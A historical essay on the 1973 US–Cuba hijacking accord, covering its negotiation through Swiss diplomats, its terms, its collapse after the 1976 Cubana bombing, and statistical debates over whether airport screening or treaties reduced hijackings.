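On 10 November 1972, three fugitives hijacked a Southern Airways jet with 31 passengers and crew after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the jet into the Oak Ridge installation. They received $2 million, wounded the co-pilot and flew to Havana. Cuba promptly arrested them and returned the ransom to the airline.

Within days, Cuban radio announced that Cuba was ready for a broad agreement with the United States. These hijackers had chosen Cuba because it had no working extradition agreement with the United States, not because they were political sympathisers or homesick exiles, and Cuba risked attracting more people like them. Porat thinks that Cuban leaders also feared a major air disaster and did not want new associations with terrorism while they were courting Latin American governments. The United States ordered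 the extradition of three hijackers who arrived ten days after the Southern Airways incident.

On 16 November, Rogers gave the Swiss ambassador in Washington, Felix Schnyder, a message for Masnata in Havana. He told Schnyder that American policy toward Cuba was unchanged. Castro wanted the Swiss to conduct the talks, and Rogers agreed, though he asked whether a different arrangement, still through the Swiss, might speed things up. The State Department official Robert Hurwitch recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder*.

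Cuban officials presented a draft to Swiss officials on 25 November. The Americans answered with a counterproposal. On 20 December Masnata asked the Cuban deputy foreign minister, Anillo Capote, whether Cuba had decided on letting a government choose between returning a hijacker and trying him where he landed. Anillo said Cuban lawyers were still studying the question, but he thought the differences could be overcome. According to Masnata's report of the meeting, included in Meyer's *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, Anillo was visibly interested when Masnata told him that the United States took account of its own laws but was not asking Cuba to change Cuban ones.

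The choice between return and trial mattered because it let each government punish hijackers without handing anyone to the other. Cuba had wanted immediate return in 1961, and the American draft of 1970 had provided for return with large exceptions. The two governments now agreed to much the same choice that the Hague Convention offered, although Cuba still refused to join the convention. Masnata settled the remaining differences over wording in January, and the text was ready on 13 February.

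That day Vallimarescu (1973), in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff*, explained to the White House how the text dealt with Cuba's other demands. The accord covered boats and attacks by exile groups, but it applied only to future acts, so Cuban exiles already in the United States were safe from being sent back.

Nixon and Rogers discussed the accord in a nine-minute telephone call at lunchtime. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists extradition, Southern Airways and normalisation of relations among the subjects. Porat quotes Nixon asking whether the accord touched on normalisation, "because that's the only thing that would concern me". Rogers then told reporters that it "does not foreshadow a change of policies". Some members of Congress hoped that the accord would lead to such a change. Senators Mike Mansfield and George Aiken had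 been urging Nixon since 1969 to talk to Cuba, and thought that hijacking talks could lead to restored relations. Nixon had forbidden Kissinger even to suggest a compromise with Cuba. Because the Swiss did the negotiating, Nixon could accept this agreement without a public meeting between American and Cuban officials.

### What each side promised

Cuba and the United States put the accord into effect by exchanging notes through diplomats of other countries rather than signing a single document. On 15 February, Rogers sent a note containing the full text to Jaroslav Zantovsky, the Czechoslovak chargé d'affaires in Washington, who accepted it for Cuba. Roa sent the same text to Masnata in Havana, who accepted it for the United States. The United Nations' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974) prints all four notes. Under the terms of each note,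 the simultaneous exchanges in the two capitals together formed the agreement.

The accord's first article applies to anyone who "seizes, removes, appropriates or diverts" an aircraft or boat registered in one country and brings it to the other. Unlike the Hague Convention, it does not require force or intimidation. A crew that flew its own airliner to Miami with nobody objecting, as a Cuban crew did in April 1958, would therefore have committed an offence.

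The accord required the country where a hijacker arrived either to return him to the country of registration for trial or to try him in its own courts for the offence that carried the most severe penalty in the circumstances. A government could not satisfy the accord by fining a hijacker for illegal entry. Unlike the Hague Convention, which left prosecutors free to drop a case, the accord required a trial. If the act was not a crime in the country of arrival, that country had to send the offender back, except for minor offences.

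The country of arrival must let the passengers, crew and aircraft go, as under the Tokyo Convention. The accord extends this duty to boats and also requires the return of any money obtained by extortion, an obvious concern after the Southern Airways ransom.

The second article dealt with Cuba's complaints about exiles. Each country had to try, "with a view to severe punishment", anyone on its territory who prepared, promoted or joined an expedition to attack aircraft or boats travelling to or from the other country, or to commit similar acts in the other country itself. The article bound both governments equally, but at the time it mainly concerned groups in Florida, such as Alpha 66. The United States had to act against planning on its own territory even if the attack started somewhere else.

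The third article required each country to apply its immigration, health and customs laws strictly to people who arrived illegally from the other. This was as close as the Americans came to accepting Cuba's rules on emigration. They could comply by applying American law to a Cuban's arrival, without treating his departure from Cuba as a crime.

The fourth article lets the country of arrival consider mitigating circumstances only if the hijacker was wanted for strictly political reasons, was in "real and imminent danger of death" and had no other practical way to leave. The hijacking must also have involved no extortion and no injury to anyone. The accord was stricter than the Cuban law of 1969, which had mentioned grave repression as well as danger of death. The Cubans who killed a guard in October 1960 and received asylum in the United States would not have qualified.

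Vallimarescu described this clause as leaving room for political asylum, and Porat interprets it the same way, but the article itself does not mention asylum. It allows a government to consider the hijacker's situation but does not specify whether that could mean a shorter sentence or no trial at all. This vagueness may have made the clause easier to accept, since the Americans could tell Congress that they had protected asylum and the Cubans could point out how few hijackers would qualify.

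The accord was to run for five years, and the two governments could renew it for another five by express decision. Either could end it earlier with six months' written notice. The accord did not provide for a court or arbitration, so a government that thought the other had broken a promise could complain through the protecting powers or give notice to end the accord.

### Stolen boats and the Cubana bombing

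Hijackings to Cuba practically stopped after February 1973, according to Fischer, although the accord was only one of several possible reasons. Cuba signed a similar agreement with Colombia in July 1974, again with Swiss help.

Relations with Washington also improved for a time. In July 1975 the Organization of American States lifted its mandatory sanctions on Cuba. The next month the U.S. State Department announced that it would license some trade between Cuba and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. By late 1976, however, the two governments were at odds over Cuba's involvement in Angola, among other things.

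Thefts of small boats strained the accord. On 2 August 1976 the Cuban foreign ministry complained about four cases in which Cubans had stolen boats to reach the United States. It warned that if the Americans did not punish the thieves, Cuba might treat their inaction as a decision to abandon the accord.

The Americans replied two weeks later in *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*. They said two of the boats had never entered American waters and were presumably lost at sea. The other two were dinghies, which the Coast Guard had recovered and would return. The Americans had found no evidence of guns or threats, so they concluded the accord required nothing more.

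Cuba had a reasonable legal argument. The accord covered anyone who "removes" or "appropriates" a boat, with no mention of force, and it required a trial or the offender's return. The Americans could not easily have excused the taking of a dinghy as a minor offence, because that exception applied only to the duty to return people whose acts were not crimes in the country of arrival. The accord's wording had left the dispute of 1970 unresolved. The United States was in effect reading the accord as an agreement against violent hijacking, while Cuba was still trying to use it against unauthorised emigration.

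On 6 October 1976, a bomb destroyed a Cubana airliner soon after it left Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. In a speech on 15 October, Castro accused American government agencies of involvement in this and other attacks, and renounced the accord. That evening, the Swiss embassy in Washington delivered a Cuban note with the text of the speech. Cuba gave the required six months' notice, so the accord stayed in force until 15 April 1977, ten months before its five-year term would have ended.

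In its reply, a second *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*, the United States called Cuba's decision "unjustified and arbitrary". It denied any involvement in the bombing and said the CIA had not known of the attacks beforehand. Castro had also complained that Washington had ignored an earlier warning about the accord. The Americans pointed out that they had answered on 17 August, and they held Cuba "strictly accountable" for any encouragement hijackers might take from its decision.

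The suspicions of 1961 had returned in a more serious form. The accord gave Cuba no way to investigate who was responsible for an attack. If people had planned the bombing on American territory, the United States had a duty to try them, but Cuba had to rely on American officials to find them.

Even so, both governments kept up some practical cooperation. Late in 1976, an American official recommended allowing Cuban airliners to fly over the United States on a new route between Havana and Montreal. An international agreement required the United States to allow the flights, according to the memorandum published by the State Department, but the official wanted Cuba to know that this did not lessen American concern about Angola or the Cubana dispute. When Roa received the American reply about the accord, he remarked that the attitude in it differed slightly from Kissinger's earlier statements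 on the bombing. A State Department official wondered whether the remark was a signal to the incoming Carter administration.

In September 1977, American diplomats returned to their old embassy building in Havana, formally as a section of the Swiss embassy, and Cuban diplomats were allowed to do the same in Washington. Cuba returned two hijackers to the United States in September 1980, more than three years after the accord lapsed. It also eventually sent back the Southern Airways hijackers for trial, although the accord had never applied to them.

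## Did the agreements reduce hijacking?

Hijackers tried to seize 31 American aircraft in 1972 but only two in 1973. The accord with Cuba took effect in February 1973, six weeks after American airlines began searching every passenger for weapons. To find out whether the accord reduced hijacking, researchers have had to separate its effect from that of the searches.

### The 1973 screening rule

American airlines had resisted searches for years. When a federal task force on hijacking first met in February 1969, the airlines had enough influence in Washington to block any measure that might inconvenience their customers, according to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013). The government therefore began with a behavioural profile, which most passengers would never notice. Landes reports that the profile had about a dozen characteristics, including being a man between 15 and 55, buying a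 one-way ticket and paying in cash.

US screening rules became stricter in stages, according to Dugan and colleagues. In October 1969, three major airlines began using weapon detectors on passengers who fitted the hijacker profile. In early 1972, the Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to screen passengers, but let them choose between the profile, a metal detector, an identity check and a physical search. From August 1972, airlines had to search anyone who fitted the profile before boarding. From 5 January 1973, they had to screen all passengers and hand luggage electronically, and a month later the agency required police officers at every checkpoint.

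The yearly figures below come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) and include failed attempts. "Small aircraft" are those outside airline service, such as private planes.

| Year | American aircraft | of these, small aircraft | of these, to Cuba | Foreign aircraft | of these, to Cuba | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
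| 1968 | 22 | 6 | 19 | 13 | 9 | 35 |
| 1969 | 40 | 0 | 37 | 47 | 33 | 87 |
| 1970 | 27 | 2 | 15 | 56 | 21 | 83 |
| 1971 | 27 | 2 | 14 | 31 | 9 | 58 |
| 1972 | 31 | 4 | 7 | 31 | 4 | 62 |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 22 |
| 1974 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 19 | 2 | 26 |
| 1975 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 25 |
| 1976 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 18 |

Attempts to hijack American aircraft to Cuba fell from seven in 1972 to none in 1973, while attempts with other destinations fell from 24 to two. The accord can hardly explain the larger fall.

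Small aircraft provide a rough control group, because the accord covered them but the screening rule applied only to airlines. Attempts on American airliners fell from 133 in 1968–72 to 12 in 1973–76. Attempts on small aircraft hardly changed, with 14 in the first five years and 13 in the next four. If people had just lost interest in hijacking, attempts on small aircraft should have fallen too. The contrast is good evidence that screening worked, although the numbers are low and some hijackers may have chosen small aircraft to avoid being searched.

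### Deterrence, fashion and imitation

Landes, an economist, published the first detailed statistical study in 1978. He compared the number of hijackings of American airliners in each quarter from 1961 to 1976 with the share of hijackers caught within a year, the share of those caught who went to prison, and the length of their sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he had to estimate their capture rates. As a check, he also measured the number of days and flights between hijackings. Under both methods, hijackings were less frequent when the risk of capture and imprisonment was higher and sentences were longer.

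Landes tested the view that hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have faded anyway, using foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad. Changes in American law enforcement tracked American hijackings more closely than foreign ones, which suggests that they did not merely coincide with the fad's rise and fall. He estimated that catching 80 per cent of hijackers in 1968–72, instead of 45 per cent, would have meant 68 to 78 fewer American hijackings, out of 124. Halving the number of foreign hijackings in those years would have meant 19 to 23 fewer.

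Landes then used figures up to the end of 1972 to estimate that, without compulsory screening or any further rise in the capture rate, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and September 1976 than the 11 that took place. He attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction to screening before boarding and the rest to a higher risk of capture once a hijacking had begun.

The accord's effect falls in this second part, since a hijacker who reached Havana could now expect trial or return. But screening contributed too, because a crew could more safely assume that a hijacker was bluffing about a weapon if he had just passed through a metal detector. Landes pointed out that only a quarter of hijackers in 1972 wanted to go to Cuba, so about three-quarters of this part probably had nothing to do with the accord. By this reasoning, the accord prevented at most about five to eight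 hijackings in under four years.

That estimate depends on Cuba's share staying at a quarter. Without the accord, Cuba might have become more attractive as hijackers ran out of other places to go. Landes could not test for this, because he had no period after 1972 with screening but without the accord.

Robert Holden's 1986 study of imitation covered American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. As Dugan and colleagues summarise his results, each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts of the same kind, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful ransom hijacking led to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Imitation accounted for 53 per cent of the rate of transport hijackings and 85 per cent of the rate of ransom hijackings. Neither failed attempts nor hijackings abroad encouraged others.

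If Holden is right, preventing one success also prevents the attempts that would have copied it, so a modest improvement in security can end a wave quickly. In that case, part of the 1973 fall might have happened without either new measure. Landes counted seventeen attempts to repeat D. B. Cooper's escape by parachute with a ransom, all of which failed. The eleven hijackers who went to prison received an average of 43 years. A modification to the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 also stopped anyone from opening the rear doors in flight. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the likely rewards were too low to tempt anyone else.

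### Testing the measures separately

Dugan and colleagues studied 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They used the number of days between attempts to estimate how the measures in force affected the rate at which another attempt followed. Their Cox proportional hazards model also accounted for the year, the hijackers' purpose and the number of recent successes.

They tested three dates. The first was October 1970, when they believed Cuba had made hijacking a crime, and the second was the American screening order of early 1972. The third, 5 February 1973, represented the metal detectors, the police at checkpoints and the accord together. The table converts their coefficients into percentage changes in the hazard. An asterisk marks a statistically significant reduction.

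| Type of hijacking | Cuba's law | 1972 screening | Early 1973 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| From American airports | −39%* | +99% | −80%* |
| From foreign airports | +26% | −40%* | −48%* |
| To Cuba | −34%* | +7% | −62%* |
| Terrorist | +119% | −64% | −47% |
| Not terrorist | −13% | −2% | −63%* |

After the date the model uses for Cuba's law, attempts became less frequent on flights to Cuba and flights from American airports, where most hijackings to Cuba began, but not elsewhere. This pattern suggests that the law deterred hijackers, but Castro had signed it in September 1969, more than a year before the model's date. Hijackings of American aircraft to Cuba fell from 37 in 1969 to 15 in 1970, so much of the decline came before that date.

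Armed air marshals may also have contributed to the change after October 1970. Landes notes that they began flying on selected American flights in the last quarter of that year and eventually numbered about 1,200. Dugan and colleagues put the chance of a hijacking to Cuba succeeding at 86 per cent before the date they used for the law and 50 per cent after it. Marshals could have caused some of that drop. So could Cuban police, because the definition of success excluded hijackers arrested immediately after landing.

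The results for the 1972 screening order are harder to believe. The order applied only to American airports, yet hijackings from those airports became more frequent while hijackings from foreign airports became less frequent. The results probably reflect other changes, such as the wave of ransom hijackings in the United States. This is also a reason to be cautious about the results for the other two dates.

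The model cannot separate the effects of the accord and the security measures on the 1973 decline, because the two began too close together. Hijackings from American airports fell more sharply than hijackings to Cuba, which fits the view that screening mattered more than the accord. But many hijackings belong to both groups, and many of the flights hijacked to Cuba started in countries that neither the accord nor the screening covered.

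None of the three sets of measures significantly reduced terrorist hijackings. Dugan and colleagues suggested that terrorists may weigh punishment differently from other criminals, since a hijacker can publicise a cause even if he is captured or killed. Their evidence for this is weak, because they had only 123 terrorist cases and the 47 per cent reduction after early 1973 was not statistically different from the 63 per cent reduction for other hijackings. In *A situational model for distinguishing terrorist and non-terrorist aerial hijackings, 1948-2007*, Fahey, LaFree and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, examined whether the circumstances of terrorist hijackings differ from those of others, which is a separate question from whether treaties deter them.

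### Hijackings to Cuba before and after the accord

Neither the American screening rule nor the accord covered foreign aircraft, yet hijackings of foreign aircraft to Cuba fell from 33 in 1969 to four in 1972. Hijackings of American aircraft to Cuba fell almost as steeply over the same period. Landes attributes the American decline partly to news about how Cuba treated hijackers, some of it from people who had come home voluntarily. Cuba had thus become much less attractive to hijackers before it made any commitment to the United States.

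The years after April 1977 provide a better test of the accord, because it had lapsed but American airports were still searching passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration counts two attempts to hijack American aircraft to Cuba in 1973–77 and 33 in 1978–82. Attempts to hijack American aircraft to other destinations rose only from 29 to 33. Screening alone evidently was not enough to keep hijackings to Cuba low.

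One reason was that metal detectors could not find gasoline. In February 1982, a man on an Air Florida flight to Key West showed a flight attendant a cigarette lighter and a plastic bottle that smelled of gasoline. Two months later, three men poured gasoline on the floor and seats of a Delta airliner approaching Miami and splashed some in a flight attendant's face, injuring her eyes. In July, two men on a commuter flight from Miami used the same method. All three aircraft landed in Havana, where Cuban authorities took the hijackers into custody.

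The end of the accord may not have caused the whole increase. There were no attempts to reach Cuba in the rest of 1977 and only three in 1978. More than half of the 33 came in 1980, shortly after the Mariel boatlift brought about 125,000 Cubans to Florida. Some of them wanted to go home. Homesickness and family troubles remained motives in later years. In March 1982, a man who tried to hijack a United flight said through another passenger that his mother had just died in Cuba.

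Attempts to hijack planes to Cuba fell from 17 in 1980 to three in 1981, although the two governments had not renewed the accord. Cuba had returned two hijackers to the United States in September 1980. The timing suggests that potential hijackers paid more attention to how Cuba treated hijackers than to whether an agreement was in force. The accord probably helped by making punishment or return more predictable, but Cuba could achieve some of the same effect without it.

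### Hijackings outside the United States

If the Hague Convention had a strong effect of its own, hijackings should have fallen in countries where compulsory screening came later. The number of hijackings of foreign aircraft, leaving out flights to Cuba, fell from 35 in 1970 to 22 in 1971, but the convention took effect only in October 1971. The number rose to 27 in 1972, the convention's first full year. It averaged 18 a year in 1971–76 and 19 in 1977–82, so it did not keep falling as more governments joined.

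The convention may still have helped despite these figures. Air traffic was growing, so the risk on any one flight may have fallen, and there might have been more hijackings without the convention. Foreign airports also introduced metal detectors at different times. Dugan and colleagues had no data on security policies outside the United States, so they could not compare countries that had only the convention with countries that also had metal detectors.

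Even so, American airliners had far fewer hijackings than foreign airliners in both 1974 and 1990. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Worldwide Criminal Acts Involving Civil Aviation* records three attempts on scheduled American airliners in 1974. All three failed, and the hijackers were captured or killed. There were 17 hijackings of foreign airliners that year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011) lists 39 hijackings of foreign airliners and one of an American airliner in 1990, two decades after governments adopted the Hague Convention.

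Hijackings from Poland in 1982 show why the duty to prosecute might not deter people. In April, eight men overpowered six security guards on a Polish airliner and forced it to West Berlin. They received prison sentences of two and a half to four years. In August, two men with fake bombs forced another Polish aircraft to Munich. In November, a militiaman assigned to guard a domestic flight hijacked it to West Berlin. Someone desperate to leave Poland might well accept a few years in a Western prison, especially if he expected to stay in the West afterwards.

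### Were the conventions mainly symbolic?

Statistical work on terrorism gives some support to the view that the conventions were mainly symbolic. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. Metal detectors did reduce hijackings, but terrorists turned to other kinds of hostage-taking. Sandler and his colleagues also argued that governments have incentives to break such agreements. On this view, a government could sign a convention to condemn hijacking without giving up much, and could still protect hijackers it sympathised with.

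Terrorist hijackings may be too narrow a test of the agreements. Only about 15 per cent of the hijackings that Dugan and colleagues studied were terrorist, and the Hague Convention applied equally to hijackers who wanted a free trip, a ransom or a new country. A treaty that governments join over many years is also unlikely to produce a sudden, measurable drop. The effect of metal detectors is much easier to test, because the United States introduced them everywhere at once.

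Defenders of the conventions can also point to changes in how governments treated hijackers. Pakistan had given asylum to the two Kashmiris who took an Indian airliner to Lahore in 1971. In August 1982, it twice refused to let Sikh hijackers land Indian aircraft there. Both aircraft returned to India, where police captured one hijacker and killed the other. The Hague Convention did not require Pakistan to turn the aircraft away, and doing so could have endangered the passengers. Pakistan may simply have wanted to avoid a dispute with India. But safe havens were becoming harder to find, and Iran, Libya and Malta also refused to let hijacked aircraft land that year.

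The conventions gave governments a common procedure for dealing with hijackers and made prosecution easier to justify, but nobody has shown that they caused a measurable fall in hijackings. Screening probably did the most to reduce hijackings on American airlines in 1973, although they had already become less attractive because ransom attempts had failed and Cuba was less welcoming. The accord with Cuba probably contributed less that year. Its value became clearer after 1977, when people carrying gasoline could get past the metal detectors and Cuba no longer had a formal duty to try or return them.

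The accord was also much cheaper than screening. Landes calculated that compulsory screening added about $194 million to security costs between 1973 and September 1976, not counting passengers' time. That came to between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, depending on how much of the reduction he credited to screening. The accord cost the two governments little more than their diplomats' work and the occasional trial, so it was worth having even if it prevented only a handful of hijackings.

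## Why hostile governments agreed on hijacking and not on terrorism

In December 1970, 74 states voted for the Hague Convention and none against. In September 1972, after eleven members of Israel's team died in an attack at the Munich Olympics, the United States proposed a similar treaty on international terrorism. It won so little support that American diplomats soon gave up on it. On 18 December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that the United States opposed, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions (*Resolution 3034 (XXVII)*, 1973 reprint).

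The hijacking treaty and the proposed terrorism treaty dealt with suspects in almost the same way. Each required a state that did not extradite a suspect to submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever" (Franck and Lockwood, 1974, *Preliminary Thoughts Towards an International Convention on Terrorism*). Many governments had accepted this duty for hijackers only two years earlier, so it was probably not the main obstacle to agreement on terrorism.

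### Losses and gains from hijacking

Most governments took hijacking seriously only after losing aircraft. The United States turned against asylum for hijackers only after hijackers began taking large numbers of American aircraft in 1968, and hijackers took two Soviet aircraft to Turkey shortly before the Hague conference.

Losses on both sides did not always lead governments to agree to return hijackers. In the summer of 1961, hijackers were taking aircraft in both directions between the United States and Cuba, but the two governments agreed to return only the aircraft. Some governments supported the Hague Convention without having suffered much. Attacks on aviation affected the airlines of 47 countries in the eighteen months from January 1969, so the airlines of at least 27 of the 74 states that voted for the convention were unaffected in that period.

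Most governments that received hijackers gained little from them. Cuba got some publicity, along with people it did not want. Even some Palestinian leaders thought hijacking did their cause more harm than good. Zoller (2018), in *Criminalizing Insurgents*, a study of Western policy toward terrorism, reports that Yasser Arafat, who led the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), opposed hijackings by the PFLP, a PLO member group. He thought they damaged the fighters' image as revolutionaries.

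Syria did gain something from the hijacking of TWA flight 840 in 1969. It kept two of the passengers, both Israeli civilians, and that December it exchanged them for two captured Syrian pilots. Israel had at first refused the exchange, which the Red Cross arranged as part of a larger swap between Israel and Egypt. Less than a year after the exchange, Syria abstained when a UN committee voted to condemn hijacking.

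### An illustrative model

A small model can show how gains and losses together affect the chance of agreement. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured what hijackings were worth to governments.

Two states each decide whether to shelter or punish hijackers who arrive from the other. A state that shelters them gains *b* = 2, perhaps from propaganda or the satisfaction of protecting people it regards as refugees. The other state loses *c* = 5, because the prospect of shelter encourages more people to hijack its aircraft.

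| | B punishes | B shelters |
|---|---|---|
| **A punishes** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +2 |
| **A shelters** | A: +2, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If the states choose only once, each does better by sheltering, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other state punishes, and −3 instead of −5 if the other shelters. Both therefore shelter and get −3, although each would have gotten 0 if both had punished. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

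Governments face the choice again with each new hijacker, which can change the result. Suppose both states punish hijackers until either state shelters one, and both shelter all hijackers from then on. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A state that breaks the arrangement gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in every later round. With each round weighted this way, the later losses total 3*w*/(1 − *w*). A state has no incentive to break the arrangement if this total is at least 2, which requires *w* to be at least 0.4.

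In general, *w* must be at least *b*/*c* for both states, each of which has its own *b* and *c*. If hijackers travel in only one direction, the receiving state's *c* is near zero, because its own aircraft aren't being hijacked to the other state. That state then has no reason to agree, even if its government cares as much about the future as the present.

In 1961 the United States was close to that position. Between May and August, hijackers tried to take four American aircraft to Cuba and succeeded with three, and Cuba was willing to return aircraft. If the American loss was *c* = 1 and the gain from accepting Cuban refugees was still *b* = 2, then *b*/*c* was 2 and no agreement was possible. Cuba had lost more and had less to gain from sheltering hijackers, so it proposed an agreement, but the United States ignored the proposal.

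By late 1972 the American loss was much larger, and Cuba's gain had probably fallen below zero, since its latest arrivals were fugitives carrying ransom money. In the model, a state with a negative *b* punishes hijackers whatever the other side does, which fits Cuba's return of two hijackers in 1980, after the accord had lapsed. The model also helps explain why the American draft of 1970 failed. Washington expected to give asylum to most hijackers from Cuba, so it was in effect asking Cuba to punish hijackers while the United States sheltered them, which is the worst outcome for Cuba in the table.

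However, the model gets the timing wrong. Hijackings of American aircraft to Cuba fell steeply between 1969 and 1972, so a government that considered only their number would have wanted an agreement more in 1969. But the danger had grown by late 1972, after the Southern Airways hijackers threatened to crash their plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge. Even a small chance of such a disaster could matter more than dozens of ordinary hijackings to Havana.

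The model also leaves out reputation. Cuba wanted better relations with Latin American governments whose airlines had also had planes hijacked to Cuba, so sheltering hijackers hurt its interests regardless of what the United States did. The model also assumes that each state can tell whether the other is punishing hijackers. In practice, the Czechoslovak and West German governments could disagree about whether the same two-year sentence counted as punishment.

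### What governments gave up

The Hague Convention was easy to obey, because Article 7 left extradition and the outcome of a case to the state holding the hijacker. Zoller thinks Cuba's practice of trying American hijackers already met the convention's standard. That may be too generous to Cuba, since the State Department knew of no such trial for hijacking in early 1969.

Cooperation depended on asking little of governments, as American officials learned when they asked for more. In December 1969 they invited fifteen countries with large airlines, mostly allies, to Washington and proposed sanctions against states that did not extradite hijackers or return aircraft. At least five delegations rejected the idea outright, all of whom worried that mandatory sanctions would force them to extradite people or to break their existing treaties.

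A treaty that requires little of its members may also achieve little. Senator William Fulbright suggested in 1971 that ratifying the Hague Convention would be meaningless without Cuba and would mislead Americans into thinking the government was doing something about hijacking. Feldman, the State Department lawyer who answered him, argued that more hijackers were taking American aircraft to other countries and that an international consensus might influence Cuba. In 1973 Cuba agreed to either return hijackers or try them, but there is no good evidence that the convention persuaded it.

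Governments also kept the power to grant asylum, which Arab states wanted for Palestinians and West European states wanted for people escaping communism, so they never had to agree on which hijackers deserved protection. That freedom was probably necessary for agreement, but it was not enough, since the 1972 terrorism draft failed even though it would also have let states refuse extradition.

### A suspect in custody

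A hijacked aircraft has to land somewhere, and the hijacker is usually on board when it does. The government there can arrest him and begin a case without first finding out whether another government sent him.

The attack at Lod Airport in May 1972 was much harder to separate from disputes between states. In *Focus on Terrorism* (1976), a set of journal articles, Andrew Pierre describes how the PFLP first contacted the Japanese gunmen in North Korea. The gunmen trained in Lebanon, then waited in Paris, Frankfurt and Rome for their mission. Their Czechoslovak weapons were acquired in Italy and paid for with Libyan money. Israel captured the only surviving gunman and sentenced him to life in prison, but his trial could not settle which governments shared the blame. The day after the attack, Israel and Lebanon circulated letters at the United Nations, each accusing the other of illegally supporting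 or inciting terrorism.

Governments could agree on a rule even when arrests would be difficult. The Montreal Convention covers saboteurs, who may be far away when their bombs explode, but such a rule is harder to apply. According to Zoller, nobody ever stood trial for the bomb that destroyed a Swissair flight in February 1970. A PFLP splinter group claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim. The Cubana bombing of 1976 also damaged the accord between Cuba and the United States more than any hijacking had.

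### Keeping hijacking apart from other disputes

Mid-level officials did most of the American work in the ICAO negotiations. Zoller traces that work to Frank Loy, the State Department official responsible for transport, and a few of the department's lawyers, who mainly wanted to get American hijackers back from Cuba. The department's Near East bureau and Kissinger's staff took no part in the early talks, and Palestinian organisations had no seat at them. The lawyers could therefore discuss hijacking as a problem of jurisdiction and extradition, although their treaty would also apply to the PFLP.

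Other disputes did intrude. After Israel raided Beirut airport in December 1968, Arab governments tried to have Israel excluded from ICAO but failed. At a meeting in Paris in September 1970, eight allies accused American officials of using ICAO for their own purposes in the Middle East. Even so, the delegates kept returning to questions that lawyers could answer.

The United States and Cuba separated hijacking from their other disputes even more thoroughly. In 1961 Cuba had wanted to use hijacking to raise those disputes, but the 1973 accord did not address most of them.

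### American power, détente and Cuban policy

The United States wrote many of the proposals on hijacking and had the largest airline industry, but it could not simply impose its view on everyone else. It failed to get compulsory extradition or sanctions from ICAO, often because its closest allies resisted, and it had to accept an article on attacks by exiles to get the accord with Cuba.

The United States was more effective where it could act alone. In August 1974 Congress required every airline flying to or from the country to screen passengers and baggage. A foreign airline that wanted American customers had to comply, whatever its government thought about extradition. The same law let the president penalise countries that supported hijacking or had lax security, but according to Zoller no president used that power.

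Détente came too late to explain the Hague Convention. It also did not secure agreement on the terrorism treaty, which the Soviet bloc and others opposed and which failed only seven months after Nixon's visit to Moscow. Better relations may have made some agreements easier. For example, Nixon supported a UN treaty to protect diplomats partly because the Soviet ambassador was complaining about attacks on Soviet offices in New York. A low-profile treaty would cost less than extra police and draw less attention to the complaints.

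Cuba's turn away from armed revolution in Latin America after 1967 is another possible cause, but Cuba had made its most generous offer in August 1961, when it was still promoting revolution abroad. In 1972 it still did not share American views of political violence. That November, just as Cuba was offering to negotiate on hijacking, its delegate at the United Nations supported Arab and African opponents of the terrorism treaty and denounced American imperialism.

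Airlines and pilots were most influential at the beginning. Knut Hammarskjöld, head of the airlines' International Air Transport Association, urged Loy to seek a multilateral solution. In September 1968, with American support, he persuaded ICAO's Assembly to take up the issue of hijacking. After that, Zoller finds, government delegates paid little attention to the industry or the unions. The pilots did not get sanctions, which they wanted above all.

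### The terrorism treaty of 1972

Two days after the Munich attack, UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim asked the General Assembly to discuss terrorism. The Assembly sent the subject to its Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions and includes every member state. The Assembly also added a study of the causes of terrorism to the agenda item's title, which then included the words "misery, frustration, grievance and despair".

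Secretary of State Rogers presented the American plan on 25 September. The United States wanted a conference early in 1973 to consider a treaty, and asked the committee to give the subject priority. Britain instead proposed a working group, which in effect gave the subject no priority. JTA's *6th Committee Debates Terrorism Issue* (1972) reported that Arab members supported the British idea.

The American draft covered anyone who unlawfully killed, seriously injured or kidnapped another person, if the act met several conditions. *Memorandum From Fernando Rondon and Richard Kennedy*, written to Kissinger, explains the main ones. The attacker had to be outside his own country. The attack also had to take place outside the country it was meant to influence, as at Munich, or harm foreigners inside that country, as at Lod. The treaty would therefore not cover "domestic" attacks in countries where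 wars of liberation were taking place. The draft also exempted military operations under the laws of war. *United Nations and International Terrorism*, a review of the UN's record, mentions another condition, that the attacker meant to win concessions from a state or international organisation or damage its interests.

Killing and kidnapping were already crimes almost everywhere. The draft's new category depended on where the attacker struck, whom he fought for and what he hoped to achieve. Under the draft, a guerrilla who killed civilians abroad to put pressure on a government would be a terrorist, but a soldier who killed civilians in a war would not.

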